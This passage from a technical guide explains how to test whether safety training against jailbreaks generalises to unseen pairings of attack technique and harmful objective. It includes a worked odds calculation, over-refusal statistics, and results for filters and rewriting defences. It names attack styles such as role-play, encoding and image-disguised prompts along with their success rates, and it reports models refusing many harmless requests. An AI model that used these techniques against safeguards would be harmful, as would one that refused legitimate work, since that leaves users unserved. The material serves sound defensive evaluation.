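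The low refusal rate on XSTest may not come from coupling itself, because the researchers also penalized the coupled model for departing from the original model's responses to harmless requests. They gave this penalty the most weight, and ordinary fine-tuning did not include it. XSTest consists of plain requests, so it does not test how the model treats a harmless story or coding task. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the coupling with only about 160 harmful examples.

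How well a model generalizes to new attack techniques depends heavily on the training method. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when the training data also included human-written jailbreaks and automatically optimized attacks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Training examples that used attack techniques barely changed the average here, but they made a large difference in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The two tests used different attacks and models, and an average could hide poor results against a particular technique, but the contrast is a good reason to choose the training method before the training data.

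### Three held-out tests

Developers often say that a guardrail generalizes to "unseen attacks", a term that can mean several things. The table covers the case where the training data includes role-play fraud requests.

| Test | Example | What the training data left out |
|---|---|---|
| New technique | Encoded fraud requests | All encoded requests |
| New objective | Role-play weapons requests | All weapons requests |
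| New combination | Role-play weapons requests | Role-play weapons requests, but not plain weapons requests |

Only the new-combination test isolates the interaction. If the model fails on a new technique, it may not recognise the technique, and if it fails on a new objective, it may not recognise the harm. In the new-combination test, the model has already learned to refuse the technique and the objective in other combinations, so an unexpectedly high failure rate suggests that the pairing is the cause.

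The experiments by Wang and colleagues, Chua and colleagues and *AttentionSwitch* test new techniques, while others test new requests or objectives. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model to respond to 100 jailbreak prompts as it would to the plain requests behind them, then tested it on 100 other requests in the same format. The technique was the same in training and testing, and requests from the same benchmark may share harm categories.

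*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) uses a design that looks more like a combination test. The researchers tested 100 requests from the training set and 100 others, each plain and with ten hand-written jailbreak prompts. But the training data had no jailbreaks, so every test with a jailbreak also tested a technique that was new to the model.

Some evidence suggests that harmful behaviour spreads across objectives. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that models trained to comply with one category of harmful request also complied with most others. The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests. Refusal does not necessarily spread in the same way. None of these experiments leaves a combination of attack technique and harmful objective out of the training data while keeping that technique and that objective in other examples.

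### A new-combination test, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model on plain fraud, role-play fraud and plain weapons requests, but on no role-play weapons requests. After training, new requests produce these failure rates, meaning the share of responses that are harmful:

| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 3% |
| Role-play | 5% | not in training |

The odds of failure are 1/99 for plain fraud, 5/95 for role-play fraud and 3/97 for plain weapons. Role-play therefore multiplies the odds by 5.2, and switching from fraud to weapons multiplies them by 3.1. If the effects add in log-odds, the predicted odds for role-play weapons requests are:

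1/99 × 5.21 × 3.06 ≈ 0.161

This corresponds to a failure rate of 0.161/1.161, or 13.9%. Adding the effects in percentage points gives a lower prediction of 1 + 4 + 2 = 7%.

If the model fails on 40% of role-play weapons requests, the odds of failure are 0.667, about four times the odds predicted on the log-odds scale. The failure rate is higher than both predictions, so the choice of scale does not explain the excess.

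This test needs many requests when failure rates are low. With 300 independent requests per cell, the 1% rate comes from only three failures. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted odds then runs from about 1 to 17, which barely excludes a perfectly separable result (a ratio of 1), if at all. The developer can use more requests in the cells with few failures, or choose a stronger version of the technique to raise all the rates.

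Even a precise result does not prove that the missing examples caused the failures, because role-play may have worked unusually well on weapons before training. To test this, the developer should train a second copy on the same total number of examples, replacing some of them with role-play weapons requests. If its failure rate on new role-play weapons requests is close to 14%, the missing examples probably caused the failures. If the rate stays near 40%, the pairing is difficult for another reason, and more examples of it may not help.

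In an eleven-by-eleven grid, the developer can leave eleven cells out of training, one in each row and each column, and test on those. This test is fairly easy because every technique still appears in training with ten objectives, and every objective with ten techniques. In the hardest version, the developer trains on only one row and one column and tests on the other 100 cells. That version matches the plan of 2,100 examples, so passing the easier test would not justify that plan.

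Developers must take care to exclude the held-out pairings from the training data. A chatbot that has already had refusal training may have seen them, so it is better to start with a model that has had none. If examples combine several techniques, as Jiang and colleagues' do, the developer must remove every example that contains a held-out pairing. Categories also overlap. For example, a request about selling weapons online may also concern fraud. To remove such overlaps, Orgad and colleagues had a model label each request with every category that fitted, then checked the remaining requests by hand. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests were left.

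### Refusing the technique whatever the request

A model can also pass the new-combination test for the wrong reason. If every role-play example in training is harmful, the model may learn to refuse all role-play. It will then refuse role-play weapons requests without having seen any, but it will also refuse to write a harmless story. Jiang and colleagues' model trained only on harmful examples had this problem. It resisted attack techniques best but refused more than half of the harmless requests in the same style.

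Each technique therefore needs harmless requests in both training and testing, on subjects close to the harmful objectives, such as a story about a chemist or an encoded question about preventing fraud. If the harmless stories are all about picnics, the model can distinguish them from harmful ones by subject and may still refuse a legitimate story about a chemist. Results should show the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests side by side for every technique, because a low attack success rate has little value if the model refuses nearly everything.

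*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 90 harmless instructions, disguised in two ways using coloured images of words. The models tested are now old. The table compares how often they refused these instructions with how often harmful requests in the same formats succeeded.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
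|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47.2% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 44.0% |

Models that refused more harmless requests tended to be harder to attack, but with only six models, the correlation could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini had almost the same attack success rate, although GPT-4o mini refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. The refusal figures may also be too high, because the scoring method gave the same score to a refusal and a failure to decode the request.

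Filters can have the same weakness. In another test by Broomfield and colleagues, two filters based on GPT-4 each blocked every harmful request that an attacker had encoded with substituted words and spread over several messages. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails also blocked 96.1% of harmless requests in that format, while the researchers' own filter blocked 2.1%. NeMo's instructions included blocking garbled language, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers' filter was less accurate on harmless requests that contained toxic words, blocking 35.7% of them.

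The researchers also tried removing the attack technique before the model judged the request. GPT-4o rewrote each disguised prompt as a plain English instruction and responded to that version. If it refused, the user received the refusal. Otherwise, GPT-4o answered the original prompt. Attack success fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo reached a similar attack success rate, 7%, but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

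Rewriting moves every prompt into the plain row of the grid, where refusal training already works best. It suits encoding and other techniques that leave a request's meaning unchanged, provided the model can decode the request. Role-play and persuasion are harder to handle because the story or argument is part of the request, and removing it may make a harmless request look harmful.

Over-refusal also depends on how the user presents harmless content. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to perform harmless tasks on sometimes sensitive text, such as translating an alarming sentence.

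| Task | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 27.7% |
| Finding keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 6.5% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling words | 186 | 0.5% |
| Decrypting text | 60 | 0% |

The texts differed between some of the tasks, so the task alone does not explain the full range from 0% to 36.7%. Still, a developer who tested over-refusal only with word shuffling would conclude there was no problem.

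The researchers then tried to reduce over-refusal by changing the model's internal activity. Removing a general refusal signal cut wrong refusals from 55% to 25%, but cut correct ones even more, from 65% to 20%. An adjustment specific to each task worked better, eliminating wrong refusals and leaving correct ones at 30%, though that is still less than half their original rate. The samples were small, and in two other models the internal difference between the two kinds of refusal was much weaker. The results support adding harmless training examples for the tasks and techniques where over-refusal occurs, instead of making the model less cautious in general.

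Some requests call for something between a refusal and a full answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training in which OpenAI rewards models for being as helpful as they safely can. Safety was the same as or better than with refusal training in all four harm categories tested. Helpfulness rose most for illicit and sensitive subjects when the user had malicious intent. So the benefit also depends on the objective, and an evaluator should check whether it depends on the technique as well.

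### From grid pattern to training decision

These decisions assume that the evaluator has ruled out judge error and looked for the cause of any interaction.

| Pattern in the grid | Training decision |
|---|---|
| No clear interaction, but wide intervals | Treat separability as unknown. Write examples for every technique with the most severe objectives, and test more requests elsewhere. |
| Held-out combinations fail about as often as predicted, with narrow intervals | Train on a subset of cells no sparser than the one tested, and keep checking some of the others. |
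| Held-out combinations fail much more often than predicted | Add examples of the severe pairings, or try a training method that generalizes better and repeat the test. |
| One technique works on most objectives | Add harmful examples of it across several objectives, with harmless examples in the same style. |
| One objective is weak under most techniques | Check whether a filter covers it, then add plain examples and examples with several techniques. |
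| A few isolated cells are weak | Add examples for those cells, then retest them and the rest of their rows and columns with new requests. |
| A technique hides the harm from the model | Add examples of that technique or rewrite prompts before judging them. Coupling alone will probably do little. |
| The model refuses harmless requests under one technique | Add harmless examples of that technique before adding any more harmful ones. |
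| Training improves the average but makes one technique more successful | Do not release on the average. Add examples of that technique and run the whole grid again. |
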